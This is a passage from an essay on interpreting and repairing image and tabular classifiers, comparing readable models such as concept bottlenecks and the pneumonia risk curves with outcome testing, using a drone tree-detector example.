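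Counterfactual distillation includes a check that needs less foresight. Bender and colleagues measure the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts as real changes of class:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{changes accepted}}{\text{changes shown}}.$$

If a detector relies on branching, the generator has to remove the branches to change its answer, and the botanist will agree that the tree has gone. The repaired detector, with weights $(0.1, 0, 0.3)$, would fail this check. To flip its answer for a leafy tree in sunshine by changing a single feature, the generator could lower brightness from 3 to just below −0.33. It would have to lower branching below −9, far outside the range in the photographs, so it would darken the picture instead. The botanist would see the same tree in worse light and reject the change. The team would learn from the low score that the repair had failed,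 and from the picture that the detector relies mainly on brightness.

This counts against the other half of the premise, because the team could discover that its repair was incomplete without first knowing the basis. A high score would be less conclusive, because the generator might be unable to vary the relevant feature or might not make changes that people can't see. According to *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), networks also use shortcuts consisting of small sets of spatial frequencies (the fine or coarse patterns that make up an image), but common methods find only shortcuts that people can see.

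Retraining can also make earlier findings about a network out of date. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and applied it again after ordinary retraining for a new task. Only 19% of the original features still appeared. Part of that loss probably occurred because the autoencoder no longer fitted the network, since it now reconstructed the network's activity worse than an output of all zeros would have. But when the researchers added a penalty that kept the activity nearly the same overall, and the autoencoder still fitted well, only 67% of the features remained.

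They propose penalising the network for activating dictionary units that were inactive on the same picture before retraining. The network then has to adapt mostly by changing the strength of features it already used. In their example, CLIP mistakes a fire engine for a pickup truck, and retraining strengthens "ladder" and weakens "red paint". This would make it easier for the tree team to see what a repair had changed. However, the penalty allows the network to strengthen any feature that was already active, so in photographs taken in sunshine it would not stop a detector from relying on brightness instead of greenness.

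## Readable models and outcome testing as alternatives

The drone company could also avoid interpreting and repairing an opaque network. Some researchers would advise it to use a model that people can read instead. Others would tell it to judge the detector by its results, as doctors judge many drugs, without asking how it works.

### Models that are readable by construction

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that any after-the-fact explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the network on every input could replace it. She proposes constraining a model's form before training, for example to a short list of rules, so that the computation itself is the explanation.

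One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which requires more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS learned three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that the two models are about equally accurate. Clerical mistakes are also less likely when there are fewer facts to enter. If people mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%, with 130 entries, and 3% with three.

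Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is most convincing when the inputs already have names, such as age and number of offences. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

She also argues that accurate readable models should generally exist, because finite data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large, varied set of these probably includes a readable one. The 50 networks that had almost the same test score but differed on stress tests suggest that such sets can be large. But a readable model could still use the wrong feature. The four toy detectors at the start were all readable and classified all the team's photographs correctly, yet two of them missed the bare tree. Because they were readable, though, anyone could see a weight of 0.7 on greenness and object to it.

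For photographs, Rudin points to prototype networks. These compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities to score each class. Rudin says these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

A person can see which parts the network matched, but not what made them similar. Suppose the tree detector's prototype is the crown of a leafy oak, with a branching value of 1 and a greenness of 3. A green net, with values of −1 and 3, is at a distance of 2 from the prototype. A bare oak, with values of 1 and −3, is at a distance of 6, so the net is the better match. For a leafy tree, the display would show one oak crown beside another, which would look reassuring and give no sign of this problem.

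### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which scores patients by a weighted sum. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

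Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that produced it. Suppose that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A network that predicts a 5% risk passes every held-out test, because the test patients had intensive care too. If the hospital then sends 1,000 patients with asthma home, deaths among them rise from 50 to 250.

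The project's researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use the network. They knew several ways to correct how it handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more care. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

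Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on data from 14,199 of the patients. It adds up separate contributions to the risk of death:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows a doctor how one feature changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a map for a pair of features. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are less readable. The curve for asthma again sloped the wrong way, and an expert could delete or redraw it. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the original project had missed both links.

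A doctor can object to the asthma curve only because the feature has a name and the direction of its effect is surprising. A spurious feature with an effect in the expected direction would attract less attention. A readable model can also become too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built another model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They looked at the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, rather than examining the whole model.

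Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change some of the other features' curves. If a hospital retrained the model without asthma, chronic lung disease might take over part of its effect, as brightness took over from greenness in the repaired tree detector. Redrawing the asthma curve without retraining would avoid this, but any other misleading curves would remain.

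### Named concepts and what leaks through them

A photograph has no column labelled "asthma" or "branching". A concept bottleneck model creates such columns by predicting named concepts from the picture and then predicting the class from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. They trained the two parts independently, one after the other, or jointly. A person can correct a concept the model gets wrong and see how the answer changes. On knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in grading arthritis from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a 0-to-3 scale.

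They also made a harder version of the bird task, pasting each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The table gives the error rate of models trained on each version.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, one part after the other | 24.3% | 49.6% |
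| Bottleneck, parts trained independently | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models made more errors than standard models on ordinary photographs but fewer when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds. The bottleneck models still got nearly half the answers wrong when the backgrounds changed, because $g$ is itself an opaque network and can recognise a wing partly by its background.

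The tree team would benefit even less. If its photographs show only leafy trees and scenes with neither branching nor greenness, the labels "branching" and "tree" apply to exactly the same photographs. A network trained to detect branching could therefore learn greenness again.

The concepts can also contain information that their names don't indicate. Suppose the branching detector gives a leafy tree a probability of 0.99, a bare tree 0.8, a green net 0.2 and an empty field 0.01. All four are correct when rounded to yes or no, but the exact values also reflect greenness, and the second part of the model can use that information. If it answers "tree" only above 0.9, it will miss the bare tree even though the displayed concept is correct.

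Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", and the data contained no fours or fives. The correct value for both concepts was therefore always "no", and guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the model was right 69% of the time. A digit's predicted probability of being a four depends on how much it resembles one, so that probability contains information about which other digit it is.

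*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the label $y$ in the predicted probabilities $\hat{c}$, beyond what the yes-or-no concepts $c$ provide:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

In the digit experiment, the true concepts give no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so the full one bit of uncertainty remains. An accuracy of 69% means that at least 0.11 bits of information leaked.

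Leakage can make up for a missing concept. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two. The true values of those two would allow an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. If the tree team left greenness off its list, a network could still use it by encoding it in the value labelled "branching". Limiting the concept values to yes or no reduces this risk but doesn't always remove it, because enough such answers together can encode more detail about a picture than their names suggest.

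Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts loses accuracy, and he argues that a leaky model can still respond properly when a person corrects its concepts. This is a reasonable defence of such models as tools for experts. It is less helpful for finding the unknown basis of an error, because a spurious feature would be in the information that the concepts don't name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem for deep networks in general.

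### What readable image models cost in accuracy

On the birds, the bottleneck models were between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, while on the knee X-rays two of the three did slightly better than it. Newer methods generate the concepts automatically, without human labels, but Espinosa Zarlenga observes that these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

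Part of the loss in accuracy may come from errors adding up. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose a test in which a model must check 27 conditions to decide whether a Sudoku solution is valid. If each check is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the model rejects a valid solution with probability $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or about 24%.

Skirzyński and colleagues also question the usual evidence, because 72 of 123 papers on concept models since 2020 used the bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete. They would compare the two kinds of model only after a person has corrected some concepts, since an expert using a bottleneck model would make such corrections. A bottleneck model that performs worse than the other kind before the corrections could perform better after them.

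In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one correct concept to a picture's description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the correct class, so the correction partly revealed the answer. A drone in flight also has no one available to correct its concepts.

### Judging by outcomes

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended opaque diagnostic software by comparing it with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients did better justified prescribing both drugs. London thought insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

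Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is only a means to other goals, such as fair or well-justified decisions, and that people can often pursue those goals directly. A hospital worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare a classifier's error rates between groups of patients.

This approach fits reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already applied reliabilism to computer simulations in 2018. Their signs of reliability included tests of the program, agreement between models with different assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise accepts that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

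Their shared argument can be put like this:

1. People may let a classifier guide an action if its errors are rare enough, given the harm they do.
2. Tests can show how rare the errors are without showing what the classifier relies on.
3. The conditions of the tests match the conditions of use.

Therefore people may let a well-tested classifier guide an action without knowing its basis.

The second premise holds only for error rates high enough for a test of a given size to rule out. The third is more doubtful. No two sets of photographs match in every respect, so the test needs to match in the respects that affect the classifier's answers, which depend on what the classifier relies on. Photographs from July and January match for a detector that relies on branching but not for one that relies on greenness, so someone who doesn't know which detector they have can't tell whether the photographs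 match by comparing them.

A defender of outcome testing can answer that random sampling makes this judgment unnecessary. A random sample of the photographs the drones actually take will differ from the rest only by chance, even in respects nobody has identified. This is a good answer, but it holds only for the period and places the sample came from.

Drug trials have the further advantage of testing an action, since researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare the results. A held-out test of the pneumonia network would have checked only its predictions under existing care. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who only need to predict what will happen, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The drug comparison would therefore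 justify an opaque classifier if researchers had tested the decisions people make with it, but a held-out score alone would not be enough.

Knowing how a drug works does not always reveal its dangers either. In the early 1970s, John Vane explained how aspirin relieves pain. It was not until the early 1980s that doctors linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. They found the link from outcomes in children, after many had taken the drug.

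### Does control require knowing how a model represents things?

A critic might reply that nobody can say when a model will stop working unless they know how it represents its subject. The concept of epistemic control helps make this objection more precise. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) argues that scientists have more control over a method the better it meets two conditions: tracking, which means the method responds to the standards of its field, and tracing, which means someone can follow how it reaches its results. A network that detects cancer from non-medical information in a scan fails the tracking condition, even when its answers are right.

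Ratti himself takes a more moderate position than the critic. He discusses Paul Humphreys's worry that a network's internal representations may not correspond to anything people can interpret, and replies that this reduces control for some purposes only. A biologist can't use such representations to explain how a cancer develops, but one who wants to sort tumours into types can compare the network's outputs with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and the measure of success, which gives them partial control over the result.

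Ratti's reply works for classification only if the comparison includes conflict cases and someone examines them separately, as in the Warwick study of tumours. By his own account of shortcuts, correct outputs are not enough to establish tracking.

The critic's claim is also too strong. Zech and colleagues worked out why a pneumonia network could fail at a new hospital without decoding its representations. To predict a failure, people need to know which association the classifier relies on and what might break it. A readable model can show the association but not always what might break it. The researchers learned from doctors that intensive care was the cause, because the asthma curve did not show it.

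### Where the two sides part

Rudin and London give different advice partly because they have different cases in mind. The better advice for the drone company depends on how stable its conditions are, whether it can undo a mistake, and how much less accurate a readable detector would be.

Outcome tests are a good guide to later performance when the images a classifier receives stay much the same. This may be true for years of a camera above a factory conveyor belt, with fixed lighting and one product. Medical images have been less stable. One of the chest X-ray networks described earlier did worse at a new hospital, and another did worse on a second set of images from the same institution. A drone that flies all year will encounter seasonal changes, but the company can at least test for those in advance.

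When mistakes are cheap or easy to undo, people can learn about a change from the mistakes it causes. Suppose a company's detector labels 100,000 photographs a day, and its error rate rises overnight from 1% to 10%. Someone who checks 100 random answers a day would typically find about ten errors instead of one, and would probably notice the change that day. By the end of the day, the detector would have made 9,000 extra errors. If all of them were missed trees, they would cost $90 in a photo album and $18 million in drones, at the prices used earlier. Duede makes a similar distinction within science. Scientists can safely use a network's output for ideas about what to investigate next, because they will then test those ideas by other means, but the network's opacity matters when the output itself is the basis for a high-stakes decision.

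The evidence on accuracy favours Rudin when the inputs are named measurements. The readable model predicted which patients would return to hospital with an AUC of 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for boosted trees, the best of the less readable methods. For images, most of the figures show some loss of accuracy, and the concepts may not be as readable as they look.

The drone company can still work out when that cost would be worth paying. Suppose its opaque detector is wrong on 1% of ordinary pictures and on every conflict case. A readable detector that truly relies on branching is wrong on 3.4% of both, a difference of 2.4 points, as in the best bottleneck result on birds. If $q$ is the share of conflict cases, the two make equally many errors when

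$$0.01\,(1-q) + q = 0.034,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.024$. The opaque detector is better in July, when conflict cases are rare, and the readable one is better once more than about one picture in 40 is a conflict case.

To make this comparison, the company needs to know how accurate a readable detector would be. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. That would suit image classifiers better, because it would apply even if the readable model were less accurate. It would also oblige the seller of a tree detector to try building a readable one.
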